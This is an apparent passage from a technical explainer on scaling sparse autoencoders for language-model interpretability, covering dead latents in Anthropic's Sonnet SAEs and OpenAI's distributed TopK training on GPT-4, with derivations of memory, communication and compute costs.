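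### Why the dead share grew with width

In April, Anthropic had reported that less than 1 percent of its latents were dead and that it could train SAEs with several million latents without problems. But 35 percent of the latents in the 4-million-latent SAE on Sonnet were dead. The detailed results in the April notes came from SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on one- and four-layer models, so the low figure may not have applied to wide SAEs on large models.

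The L1 penalty is one known cause of dead latents. According to the February 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, it can switch off latents before they learn a useful direction. Whenever such a latent activates, it adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so the gradient pushes its activation down.

Latents can also be dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced such deaths to activations whose mean μ is large compared with their variation σ from token to token. A latent whose encoder row points away from a large mean has a negative pre-activation on every token. With γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the expected share of such latents is

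$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C here is a constant that depends on the number of tokens tested, about 4.26 for 100,000. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, γ predicted the ranking of initial death rates well (a rank correlation of 0.82 for deaths of this kind). Subtracting the mean from the activations removed this cause.

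However, a large mean can explain few of the dead latents in Sonnet's SAEs. All three SAEs used the same activations, and the formula does not depend on the number of latents, so a large mean should have killed about the same share of latents in each, provided that Anthropic initialised them in the same way. Latents that were dead from the start would have stayed dead, so that share can be no more than roughly 2 percent, the share that was dead in the narrowest SAE. Simon and colleagues were able to train TopK SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tested, which also suggests that language models rarely have this problem.

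Anthropic had itself noted that the reconstruction error at initialisation grows with width and might cause problems in very wide SAEs. Under the April recipe, the decoder columns start in random directions with a fixed length c, the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, and the biases start at zero. About half the latents are then active on each token, and averaging over random directions gives an initial reconstruction of

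$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{n c^2}{2d}\,x$$

If d = 4,096 and c = 0.1, a value Anthropic considered reasonable in most cases, the reconstruction starts at 1.3 times the size of the activation with a million latents, 5 times with 4 million and 41 times with 34 million. Even with c = 0.05, the lowest value Anthropic mentioned, the widest SAE's reconstruction would start at 10 times the activation's size. Training would have to begin by pushing most latents down, and some could end up below zero on every token. This fits the rise in dead latents as SAEs get wider, but it is a calculation, not an experimental result.

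A shortage of examples may also have contributed. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens appears about 68 times in 820 million tokens, the larger of the two default amounts. If the number of latents grows faster than the number of steps, the latents for the rarest concepts are trained on fewer and fewer examples.

Dead latents affected the losses measured in the sweep, so the sweep partly accounted for them. It found the best split for this recipe, including the compute wasted on dead latents. But if the share of dead latents rose sharply beyond the widths in the sweep, the extrapolation would have given too many latents. A recipe with fewer dead latents could also have a different optimum.

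### What a low loss leaves out

The method assumes that a lower loss means a better dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found the loss a useful proxy for dictionary quality, since SAEs with low losses tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that it was the best proxy.

SAEs with almost the same loss can differ considerably in sparsity. In one case, Anthropic halved the number of latents and doubled the training time, which left compute unchanged. Reconstruction error and L1 norm changed by less than 1 percent, but the number of active latents per token fell by 30 percent. The loss gives little reason to prefer either SAE, although the sparser one may be easier to interpret.

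*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes how an SAE's loss can improve without the SAE finding new concepts. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, may form a circle or another continuous shape (a manifold) instead of a single direction. An SAE can lower its loss by covering such a shape with more and more latents, each representing a small piece of it.

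In their model, the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and its share of the loss falls as m^−β when m latents represent it. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts D that N latents discover grows as

$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

so the share of latents that find something new shrinks towards zero. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real language models. When they trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the benefit of adding latents levelled off early.

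Widening the SAEs on Sonnet split some latents into finer ones and added new ones. One latent for San Francisco in the narrowest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the widest. The two wider SAEs also had latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the narrowest. Because of the splitting, the widest SAE's 11.7 million live latents probably represent fewer than 11.7 million separate concepts, but nobody knows how many fewer.

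### Later recipes

In June 2024, Anthropic compared its L1 recipe with TopK and with Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Both alternatives gave clearly better reconstructions for the same number of active latents, even though the team had spent less effort tuning them and had not added OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents. Anthropic attributed the gain mainly to less shrinkage of active latents. In a blind rating of 100 latents, the team found no discernible difference in interpretability between the methods.

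By January 2025, Anthropic had changed most of its recipe. The January edition of *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses JumpReLU and a penalty based on tanh, a function that levels off for large inputs, so the penalty barely shrinks strongly active latents. Anthropic had tried a tanh penalty a year earlier but dropped it because the latents were harder to interpret. After the June comparison, it suspected that this might be less of a problem in wide, very sparse dictionaries.

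Several of the other changes reduce the number of dead latents:

- Anthropic sets each latent's initial bias from a sample of data so that the latent activates on a fraction 10,000/n of tokens. With 34 million latents and the new batch size of 32,768, each latent would activate about ten times per batch at the start, whether or not it points away from the mean activation.
- The encoder starts as d/n times the decoder's transpose. This factor cancels the growth of the initial reconstruction with width.
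- An extra term in the loss, the pre-act loss, gives inactive latents a small gradient. The published formula uses the latent's value after thresholding, but the name suggests that Anthropic meant the pre-activation.
- The sparsity penalty increases over the entire run instead of the first 5 percent, which gives latents more time to find a useful direction.

Anthropic calls the pre-act loss extremely helpful but gives no new figures for the share of dead latents, and it did not test every change separately. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, recommends the recipe but notes that it came without code, benchmarks or theoretical justification. The new batch size is 8 to 16 times the old one, and Anthropic believes that it, like the old one, is below the critical batch size. The increase may have been meant to use the hardware better, but Anthropic does not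 explain it.

Anthropic's October 2025 *Circuits Updates* replaced purely random starting directions with ones based on real activations. The method picks one activation per latent, subtracts the mean of the selected activations, and blends the result with random noise. On an SAE with 524,000 latents, trained on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been pretrained, this lowered the number of active latents by about 17 percent and reduced reconstruction error by about 4 percent. That SAE was 1/64 as wide as the largest one on Sonnet, and the results do not include the share of latents that were dead.

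The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs trained on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. These SAEs give people fewer active latents to read, but the update does not revise the recipe for training on individual tokens.

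## OpenAI's 16-million-latent run on GPT-4

OpenAI's largest SAE had half as many latents as Anthropic's, but OpenAI published far more about the systems behind it. Gao and colleagues trained it on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, using the TopK rule, batches of 131,072 tokens, and a dictionary split into 512 shards. Splitting the dictionary makes TopK harder to compute. A large batch makes it more efficient to use many devices, but it also changes how much the SAE learns from a given amount of compute.

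The length of GPT-4's activations is not public, so the calculations below assume d = 4,096, as in the earlier example. The sizes in bytes are proportional to d.

### Fitting 137 billion parameters

With n = 2^24 (16,777,216 latents), the encoder and decoder together have 2 × n × d parameters, or 137 billion. The optimiser state multiplies this several times, and the pre-activations for one large batch take even more memory:

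| Stored at 32 bits | Whole SAE | Each of 512 shards |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16.8 million | 32,768 |
| Parameters | 550 GB | 1.1 GB |
| Gradients, Adam moments and averaged weights | 2.2 TB | 4.3 GB |
| Dense pre-activations for 131,072 tokens | 8.8 TB | 17.2 GB |

The parameters and optimiser state would fill 35 H100s. Storing the pre-activations for a full batch as well would raise the total to about 145, though processing the batch in smaller pieces would lower it. Both numbers are well below the 512 accelerators OpenAI used, so if those had similar memory, OpenAI probably used the extra ones to shorten the run.

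Newer techniques need much less memory per latent. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire fitted an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single H100, for activations of length 2,304. The method keeps the weights at 16 bits and Adam's moments at 8 bits, and recomputes the widest arrays block by block instead of storing them. Peak memory was 45.5 GiB with batches of 4,096 tokens. An SAE of this width did not fit on the GPU at full precision.

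Scaling that figure up to 16 million latents and d = 4,096 gives about 1,300 GiB, or 17 GPUs, so even this recipe would have to split OpenAI's dictionary across GPUs. In tests on a narrower SAE, the recipe's 8-bit moments also made reconstruction about 23 times worse on rare tokens with very large activations. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small changes survive on average, reduced the factor to about two. The million-latent run showed that training fits in memory, but at 200 steps it was too short to show whether the resulting dictionary is good.

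Training time is another reason to use many devices. One H100 would need about three months to train a million latents on 40 billion tokens, at the 0.81 seconds per step that chanind-goodfire measured with stochastic rounding. OpenAI trained 16 million latents on the same number of tokens.

### Why two common methods do not suit an SAE

Engineers who train large language models often use pipeline parallelism, which gives each device a few consecutive layers. The devices work on different parts of the batch at the same time. An SAE has only an encoder and a decoder, so a pipeline could use at most two devices, and each would have to hold 275 GB of weights.

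Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) divides the stored weights among all devices. Just before a layer runs, every device collects that layer's full weights from the others, applies them to its own part of the batch and then discards them. This suits deep networks, where each layer is a small part of the model and the devices can collect the next layer while they compute the current one. An SAE has only two layers, so each is half of the model. Even at 16 bits, the encoder takes 137 GB, which is too much for an H100, and the devices have little else to compute while the weights arrive.

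Gao and colleagues rule out both methods because an SAE has so few layers. For FSDP, the amount of data to move is a stronger objection. An engineer could get around the memory problem by collecting the weights in blocks of latents, as in the recomputation described above, but every device would still have to receive all 137 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight and an assumed 50 GB per second, collecting them once would take 5.5 seconds. With the batch divided over 512 devices, each would process 256 tokens, and a full dense step on those would take about 0.2 seconds at an H100's peak speed.

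### Exchanging outputs instead of gradients

Tensor sharding leaves the weights where they are, and the devices sum only their contributions to the reconstruction, an array of B × d entries. In the backward pass, only the gradient of b_pre, a single vector of length d, requires another sum. Data parallelism would instead sum 2 × n × d gradients. For this run, the ratio between the two arrays is

$$\frac{2nd}{Bd} = \frac{2n}{B} = \frac{33{,}554{,}432}{131{,}072} = 256$$

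At 32 bits, the outputs take 2.1 GB and the gradients take 550 GB. Data parallelism would break even only with a batch of 34 million tokens, twice the number of latents.

The two methods can also be combined, and OpenAI used both. Suppose P devices form R copies of the SAE, each split into P/R shards. Each copy processes B/R tokens, so its devices sum (B/R) × d outputs. Corresponding shards in different copies then sum their gradients, which have 2ndR/P entries per shard. Adding copies makes the sum of outputs smaller and the sum of gradients larger. The total is smallest when

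$$R = \sqrt{\frac{BP}{2n}}$$

For 512 devices and a batch of 131,072, this gives R = 16 for an SAE with 131,072 latents, about 6 for one with a million and 1.4 for one with 16 million. For the 16-million-latent SAE, a single copy split across all 512 devices therefore moves about as little data as any other arrangement. Narrower SAEs move less data with fewer shards and more copies.

Tensor sharding still requires substantial communication. In an efficient all-reduce, each device sends about twice the size of the array, or 2.1 GB in total if the outputs have 16 bits each. At an assumed network speed of 50 GB per second, this takes 43 milliseconds. The encoder's forward product takes 35 milliseconds per device at an H100's peak speed, so communication may well have taken as long as the largest single piece of arithmetic.

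In a deep network, the devices could do much of this communication while computing other layers. Gao and colleagues found few opportunities for such overlap in an SAE. They made training slightly faster by transferring activations to the accelerators and exchanging encoder gradients between copies of the SAE while other work was running.

### Finding the largest k latents across devices

No device can apply TopK alone, but each can rule out most of its 32,768 latents, because a latent outside the device's own top k cannot be in the global top k. Each device could therefore use an all-gather to share its k largest values for every token with all the others. Each would then find the k-th largest value overall and keep those of its own latents that reach it.

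This method is exact but wasteful. With k = 128 and 16 shards, the devices would exchange 2,048 candidates per token to choose 128. With k = 256 and 512 shards, they would exchange 131,072 per token. For a batch of 131,072 tokens, those values take 69 GB at 32 bits each, more than 30 times as much as the outputs.

To reduce this traffic, Gao and colleagues truncated each shard's list to a "capacity factor" of 2. They did not define the term for SAEs. It comes from mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many subnetworks. There, the capacity factor limits how many tokens one subnetwork accepts, as a multiple of its even share. With S shards, the natural interpretation for an SAE is that each may send up to twice its even share of the k latents:

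$$c = \frac{2k}{S}$$

For k = 128 and 16 shards, the even share is 8 candidates per shard. Each device sends twice that, or 16, so the devices exchange 256 candidates per token instead of 2,048.

The selection is now approximate. If 18 of the 128 largest latents are in one shard, that shard can send only 16 of them. The next two largest latents from other shards take the other two places, so every token still has 128 active latents.

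How often this happens depends on how evenly the largest latents are spread across shards. The latents start with random directions, so it is plausible that each of the largest falls in a random shard. In that case, the number in one shard follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability 1/S. With 16 shards, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so the limit of 16 is almost three standard deviations above the mean. A given shard would exceed the limit on 0.27 percent of tokens, and at least one of the 16 would do so on about 4 percent. On average, truncation would remove about one in 1,800 of the latents that belong in the top k.

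With more shards, each one's even share is smaller and varies more in relative terms:

| k | Shards | Even share | Limit per shard | Chance that a shard exceeds it | Share of the true top k lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| 128 | 64 | 2 | 4 | 5% | 4% |
| 512 | 512 | 1 | 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 256 | 512 | 0.5 | 1 | 9% | 21% |

With 512 shards and a capacity factor of 2, each shard can send at least one candidate only if k is at least 256. If the factor had this meaning in the 16-million-latent run, the truncated rule differed considerably from an exact TopK. The effect on the reconstruction would be smaller than the last column suggests, because truncation always removes a shard's smallest candidates and the weights adapt to the rule during training. Gao and colleagues do not report how many latents truncation excluded.

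"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" notes that further savings are possible but would require changes to NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, though it does not specify the changes. NCCL's all-gather requires a message of the same size from every device, so a shard with no strong candidates must send as many values as a shard with many. An all-gather with variable sizes could avoid this and would make a strict limit less necessary.

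OpenAI accepted these complications because TopK had consistently outperformed every alternative it tried in extensive small-scale tests, as Gao and colleagues recalled in an online discussion of the work. ReLU and JumpReLU need no such all-gather. They could also have saved computation, because a sparse SAE of either kind has few active latents, although the number varies from token to token.

### Why the batch had 131,072 tokens

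Earlier work, including Anthropic's, typically used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues say they used much larger batches to increase parallelism. Some of the work in a training step is the same regardless of the number of tokens, so a larger batch requires less of that work per token.

For one shard of 32,768 latents, the main costs can be estimated with the H100 speeds used earlier and a network speed of 50 GB per second:

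| | Batch of 4,096 | Batch of 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward product | 1.1 ms | 35 ms |
| Sum of outputs across devices, 16 bits | 1.3 ms | 43 ms |
| Update of weights, Adam moments and averaged weights | 2.9 ms | 2.9 ms |
| Steps for 40 billion tokens | 9.8 million | 305,000 |

With the smaller batch, updating the weights would take more than twice as long as the encoder's forward product. Over 40 billion tokens, the updates alone would take nearly 8 hours, compared with 15 minutes for the larger batch. OpenAI also rescaled every decoder column to length 1 after each step, which requires another pass over half the weights.

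Summing the outputs across devices takes the same amount of traffic per token at either batch size, because the array being summed grows with the batch. But every exchange between devices also has a start-up delay that hardly depends on message size, and with the smaller batch this delay would occur 32 times as often. If there are several copies of the SAE, they exchange gradients once per step, so the larger batch reduces this traffic per token 32-fold.

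A wide, sparse dictionary is another reason to use large batches, because each latent is active on only Bk/n tokens per batch on average. With k = 128 and 16.8 million latents, this is one token in a batch of 131,072 and 0.03 tokens in a batch of 4,096. With the smaller batch, most latents would receive no gradient from the reconstruction error in most steps, but Adam would still update all of their weights at every step based on earlier gradients.

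Large batches also affect how Adam has to be configured. OpenAI averaged the gradient over the batch, so if a latent is active on a single token, its gradient is 1/131,072 of what that token alone would give. Adam divides its running average of the gradient by the square root of its running average of squared gradients, plus a small constant ε:

$$\Delta w \propto \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

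The division normally cancels the overall scale of the gradients, but when the gradients become as small as ε, it no longer does, and the updates shrink. Gao and colleagues set ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments and lowered it further for some of the largest runs. Once ε was small enough, its exact value made little difference.

### What a large batch costs in learning

A large batch uses the hardware better, but that is not enough to justify it if the SAE learns less from each token. Gao and colleagues found that batch size substantially affected the loss for a fixed amount of compute, but hardly affected it at convergence, provided they also adjusted the other settings. They showed the convergence result on SAEs for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019.

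The critical batch size can explain both findings. Above that size, a larger batch improves the gradient too little to make up for the smaller number of updates, so a run with a limited budget ends with a higher loss. A run that continues until the loss stops falling gets enough updates even with large batches. OpenAI's batches were four times the 32,768 tokens that Anthropic later believed to be below the critical size.

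OpenAI thus accepted less efficient use of compute in short runs so that it could spread the work over many devices. Batch size is one of the clearest cases in which the hardware influenced the recipe. The evidence that the large batch did no harm is weaker for the largest SAE than for the smaller ones, because the largest never converged. The batch size may have affected its final loss, but no published comparison shows by how much.

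Gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update when the gradient is unusually large, was necessary to prevent SAEs on GPT-4 from diverging at high learning rates. It substantially changed the loss at fixed compute but not at convergence.

### Training to a compute budget or to convergence

OpenAI used two methods to decide how long to train. One is the method Anthropic used for Claude 3 Sonnet, which finds the lowest loss for each amount of compute C. Gao and colleagues call the result L(C) and fitted it for GPT-4 as

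$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

L is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, and C is compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The constant 0.09 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. Ten times the compute reduces the error above 0.09 by 18 percent, and halving that portion takes about 3,800 times the compute.

Gao and colleagues considered this method "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. A language model's loss measures its predictions, which are what its users want, whereas an SAE's loss measures reconstruction, which is only a means of learning the latents that its users want. A wider SAE also has an easier task, since it can choose its k active latents from a larger set. A dictionary of unlimited width could have one latent for every point in the space, and would then reconstruct every activation perfectly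 with a single latent while revealing nothing about the structure of the activations.

The other method is to train each SAE until its loss stops falling by more than a small tolerance. The loss at convergence, L(N), measures the best reconstruction that a dictionary of a given width can reach with the training recipe, regardless of compute. Ideally, Gao and colleagues would have stopped training somewhere between the two methods' stopping points.

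The method also affects the best learning rate, which was about four times lower for training to convergence than for a fixed compute budget. The highest rate at which training still converged fell as 1/√n, so an SAE 16 times as wide needs a rate four times lower. OpenAI extrapolated such trends from small runs, and Gao and colleagues wrote that it had worked out how to scale all the relevant settings by the time it launched the largest run.

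### How the token budget grows with width

The number of tokens T needed to reach convergence grew more slowly than the number of latents. For GPT-2 small, it grew as about n^0.6, and for GPT-4 as about n^0.65. Compute is proportional to n × T, so for GPT-4

$$T \propto n^{0.65}, \qquad C \propto n^{1.65}$$

An SAE 16 times as wide therefore needs about 6 times as many tokens and 97 times as much compute.

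The benefit of the extra width depends on k. Gao and colleagues fitted the loss at convergence as a function of both:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The second term does not contain n, so it is the error that remains however wide the dictionary becomes. In the first term, the product of the two logarithms makes width more useful when more latents are active. At k = 32, this term falls as n^−0.16, while at k = 128 it falls as n^−0.22. Combining the two scaling laws shows what each increase in width requires and what it achieves at k = 128:

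| Width | Tokens | Compute | Average examples per latent | Error that width can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | ×1.6 | ×3.1 | ×0.78 | ×0.86 |
| ×4 | ×2.5 | ×9.8 | ×0.62 | ×0.74 |
| ×16 | ×6.1 | ×97 | ×0.38 | ×0.54 |
| ×128 | ×23 | ×3,000 | ×0.18 | ×0.34 |

The last row is for an increase from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million. According to the formula, this would reduce the total error from about 0.34 to 0.23. At both widths, 0.18 of the error does not depend on width.

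An average latent is active on kT/n tokens during training, and this number, listed in the column for examples per latent, falls as n^−0.35. Gao and colleagues point out that it would eventually approach zero if the token budget kept growing more slowly than the width, so the trend cannot continue forever. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, the case Templeton and colleagues considered, 16 times the width would take 256 times the compute instead of 97 times. OpenAI's measurements don't show where the sublinear trend ends.

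The exponents are also uncertain. Gao and colleagues describe the individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a few widely spaced learning rates and the number of tokens to convergence depends on the rate. In one sweep over SAEs with 2,048 to 65,536 latents, convergence took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens. At a single width, the number fell from 7.9 to 2.0 billion as the learning rate rose. Such differences can easily change an exponent fitted over a limited range of widths.

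Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, holding k fixed. The larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the SAE became wider. An SAE that is wide enough for a small model may therefore fail to reconstruct much more of a large model's activations.

### Stopping at 40 billion tokens

Training of the 16-million-latent SAE stopped after 40 billion tokens, or about 305,000 steps. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train it to convergence, so they left it out of the series they used to derive the scaling law.

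OpenAI did not estimate how many more tokens the 16-million-latent SAE needed to converge. The 7.9 billion and 2.0 billion tokens in their sweep probably belong to SAEs with 65,536 latents, since wider SAEs take longer to converge. The largest SAE was 256 times as wide, so multiplying those two counts by 256^0.65, or about 37, gives 70 to 290 billion tokens. This estimate is very rough because it extends a noisy trend far beyond the widths in the sweep, but it is consistent with a run that ended well before convergence.

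OpenAI trained its baseline ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small with eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, or 51 billion in total. These SAEs were far narrower than the one trained on GPT-4 but processed more tokens. Repeating data takes less compute than running the language model on new text, although Bricken and colleagues had advised against training on the same activation twice.

Gao and colleagues tested the SAE by replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how well the model still predicted text. The loss rose to that of a language model trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. An older metric compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero, and the SAE scores 98.2 percent on it. That metric is lenient because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high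 score.

Longer training might have improved the latents as well as the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues tested how well individual latents could predict labels in 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. For several SAEs on GPT-4, these predictions kept improving throughout training, even though the training objective didn't include the tasks.

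## OpenAI's sparse kernels and the encoder that stays dense

OpenAI's GPU kernels skip the inactive latents in every product of a training step except the encoder's forward pass, which has to compute every pre-activation. Gao and colleagues say the kernels were important for scaling to many latents because they raised throughput and reduced memory use.

### Two kernels

The kernel DenseSparseMatmul multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one. In the decoder's forward pass, the sparse matrix holds the latents, stored as k positions and k values for each token. The kernel fetches the decoder directions at those positions and adds them up, each multiplied by its value:

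```
for each token t:
    total = b_pre
    for j = 1 to k:
        i = index[t, j]                      # an active latent
        total = total + value[t, j] * W[i]   # W[i] is its direction
    reconstruction[t] = total
```

This takes about 2kd operations per token, while the dense product takes 2nd.

The other kernel, MatmulAtSparseIndices, computes only chosen entries of the product of two dense matrices. It can skip the others because each entry is a separate dot product. The gradient of a latent, for example, is the dot product of the token's reconstruction error with that latent's decoder direction, and training needs it only for the k active latents.

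The decoder's memory layout affects how efficiently both kernels read it. In the usual d × n layout, each latent's direction is a column whose consecutive entries lie n numbers apart. A GPU fetches memory in 32-byte pieces, so reading one 4-byte number from each piece wastes seven-eighths of the traffic. OpenAI therefore stored the decoder transposed, with each direction in one contiguous row.

Even with this layout, the time saved is much smaller than the arithmetic saved. Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* explains that skipping arithmetic often makes a model slower, because GPUs are built for regular blocks of work and sparsity makes memory access irregular. With 16-bit weights, the loop above performs about one operation per byte it reads, while an H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. With a million latents and k = 32, the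 loop does 1/32,768 of the dense arithmetic but would run only about 110 times as fast as the dense version. Unless the chip can reuse directions from its cache, the sparse version is faster only when the number of latents exceeds about 300 times k, which is about 38,000 latents for k = 128.

Published timings also show moderate gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared ways of decoding the same active latents in a dictionary that spans several layers. The whole training step ran about 1.6 times as fast with a fused loop as with a dense product. *Flash-SAE*, an open-source set of kernels, lists a 13.6-fold speedup for the decoder alone. If the decoder's forward product took one-sixth of the time of a dense step, speeding up only that product by this factor would make the step 18 percent faster.

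### Replacing five of the six products

Of the six matrix products in a training step, OpenAI kept one dense:

| Product | OpenAI's method | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | ordinary dense product | 2nd |
| Decoder forward | DenseSparseMatmul | 2kd |
| Decoder weight gradient | DenseSparseMatmul | 2kd |
| Latent gradient | MatmulAtSparseIndices | 2kd |
| Encoder weight gradient | DenseSparseMatmul | 2kd |
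| Input-side gradient, for b_pre | sum over the batch first | 2nd/B |

These replacements are exact because the terms they omit are all zero. A latent that TopK has set to zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction and receives no gradient.

The two weight gradients are harder to parallelise than the decoder's forward pass because each token adds to k rows of each gradient, and several tokens may add to the same row at once. A kernel must either sort the token-latent pairs by latent or use atomic additions, which prevent one update from overwriting another.

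The gradient for b_pre uses an algebraic shortcut. Let g_t be the vector of pre-activation gradients for token t. The encoder's contribution to the gradient of b_pre is

$$-\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^\top g_t = -W_{\text{enc}}^\top \sum_t g_t$$

The left side multiplies each token's gradient by the encoder matrix separately. The kernel computes the right side instead, adding up the gradients first so that the whole batch needs only one product. With a batch of 131,072 tokens, the remaining arithmetic per token is negligible.

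Adding up the table gives the largest possible saving:

$$\frac{12nd}{2nd + 8kd + 2nd/B} = \frac{6}{1 + 4k/n + 1/B}$$

The result approaches 6 as the latents become sparser and the batch larger. It is 5.9 for 32,768 latents with k = 128. Without the offset b_pre, the limit is 5.

Gao and colleagues report that in practice the encoder's forward product does account for much of the compute.

The formula counts only matrix products. Adam still updates every weight at every step, and sparse kernels do not make that faster. For the earlier example of a million latents with d = 4,096, the following estimates assume k = 32 and a hypothetical single device with the speed of an H100 and enough memory:

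| | Batch of 4,096 | Batch of 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Six dense products | 211 ms | 6,760 ms |
| Encoder forward product alone | 35 ms | 1,130 ms |
| Sparse replacements for the other five | 4 ms | 44 ms |
| Adam update | 72 ms | 72 ms |
| Speedup of the whole step | 2.5 | 5.5 |

With the smaller batch, the Adam update takes twice as long as the encoder product, and training loses most of the benefit of sparsity. OpenAI's large batches therefore also helped it benefit more from its sparse kernels.

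Gao and colleagues also claim that, at the very largest scales, a naive implementation can be an order of magnitude slower than theirs. This comparison covers the whole system, including how it divides the SAE across devices and how much data it moves, whereas the sixfold limit is theoretical and covers only the arithmetic that sparsity saves. OpenAI also wrote many kernels that fuse several operations, which reduces memory traffic without changing the amount of arithmetic. The published results do not show how much each part contributed, or how close the sparse kernels came to the sixfold limit.

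### Sparse kernels under other activation rules

A fixed k makes these kernels simpler, because the lists of positions and values have the same length for every token. With JumpReLU, the number of active latents varies from token to token. *Speeding up JumpReLU SAE inference*, a LessWrong post about kernels for running trained SAEs, describes two ways to handle this. One kernel first counts the active latents for each token so that it can reserve the right amount of memory. The other reserves memory for a fixed maximum number, and the user has to check that no token exceeds it or accept the risk that one does.

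Under Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, about half the latents are active at the start of training, so sparse kernels would be slower than dense products until the SAE became sparse. TopK is sparse from the first step, a hardware advantage that partly offsets the extra all-gather it needs when the dictionary is split across devices.

### Reuse in open training code

OpenAI published its kernels, which are written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes an extension that computes the squared error inside the sparse decoder kernel. For 65,536 latents with k = 128, this shortened a step from 10.48 to 9.92 milliseconds, or about 5 percent, without changing peak memory. The test used batches of only 64 tokens. At that size, the encoder's forward product would take about 0.02 milliseconds on an H100 at peak speed, so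 nearly all the measured time must have gone to other work, such as moving weights. The test is therefore weak evidence about large batches.

At least part of the code released with that work has a different origin. According to the description of *Flex SAE Kernels*, its TopK kernel is a slightly modified version of one from xformers, Meta's library of components for transformers. OpenAI's training recipe has been adopted more widely than its code. The sparsify library from the research group EleutherAI also trains TopK SAEs, but the memory-saving measure in its documentation is to process the batch in smaller pieces.

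### The memory the encoder needs

In the 16-million-latent run, one shard's pre-activations for a full batch, stored at 16 bits, take

$$131{,}072 \times 32{,}768 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 8.6 \text{ GB}$$

This is about eight times the size of the shard's parameters at 32 bits. A dense implementation may need up to four arrays of this size, for the pre-activations, the latents after TopK and the gradients of both. Together they would take 34 GB per shard.

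With sparse kernels, only the pre-activations need a full-size array. If k = 128, the active latents for the entire batch take 134 MB across all shards, at 4 bytes for each value and 4 for its position. The backward pass needs only these values and positions, so the program can discard the pre-activations once it has selected the active latents. Gao and colleagues found that the pre-activations still account for much of the memory while they exist.

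Splitting the batch into microbatches shrinks the array in proportion. Microbatches of 8,192 tokens would need 0.54 GB per shard at a time, and summing their gradients gives the same update as the full batch. An example in EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* accumulates gradients over eight minibatches and splits each in two before the encoder, to fit the run in 48 GB on each of eight GPUs. The encoder's total arithmetic is unchanged, but microbatches that are too small use the GPU less efficiently.

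The block-by-block recomputation that chanind-goodfire used also saves memory but takes extra time. For an SAE with 524,288 latents, using blocks of 65,536 latents lowered peak memory from 44.6 to 22.9 GiB and raised the time per step from 0.255 to 0.354 seconds.

In the same experiments, this one array at first cancelled out the savings from lower precision. All eleven precision settings, from full 32-bit training down to 4-bit optimiser state, reached the same maximum width on the same GPU. The code kept a few small quantities, such as biases, at 32 bits for numerical safety, and wherever one of them was combined with the widest array, the whole array became 32-bit. Converting the small quantities to the array's precision before combining them cut peak memory from 42.7 to 22.5 GiB and doubled the number of latents that fit.

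### AuxK and dead latents

Sparse kernels skip dead latents in five of the six products, but the encoder's forward product, which takes the most compute, still uses as much on a dead latent as on a live one.

TopK gives a dead latent no way back. It receives a gradient only if it is among the k largest on some token, and live latents always rank above it. OpenAI's auxiliary loss, AuxK, makes the dead latents compete only with one another:

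1. Count the tokens since each latent was last active, and flag it as dead after 10 million, which is about 76 batches of 131,072.
2. Compute the normal reconstruction x̂ and its error, e = x − x̂.
3. For each token, select the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them.
4. Use their decoder directions to form a reconstruction ê of the error.
5. Add the squared difference to the loss with a small weight α, typically 1/32.

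$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

Dead latents are trained to predict the error, so they learn to represent what the live ones missed. Once a dead latent predicts part of the error well enough, it can rank among the top k and return to normal training. Gao and colleagues describe the method as similar to "ghost grads", an earlier technique from Anthropic.

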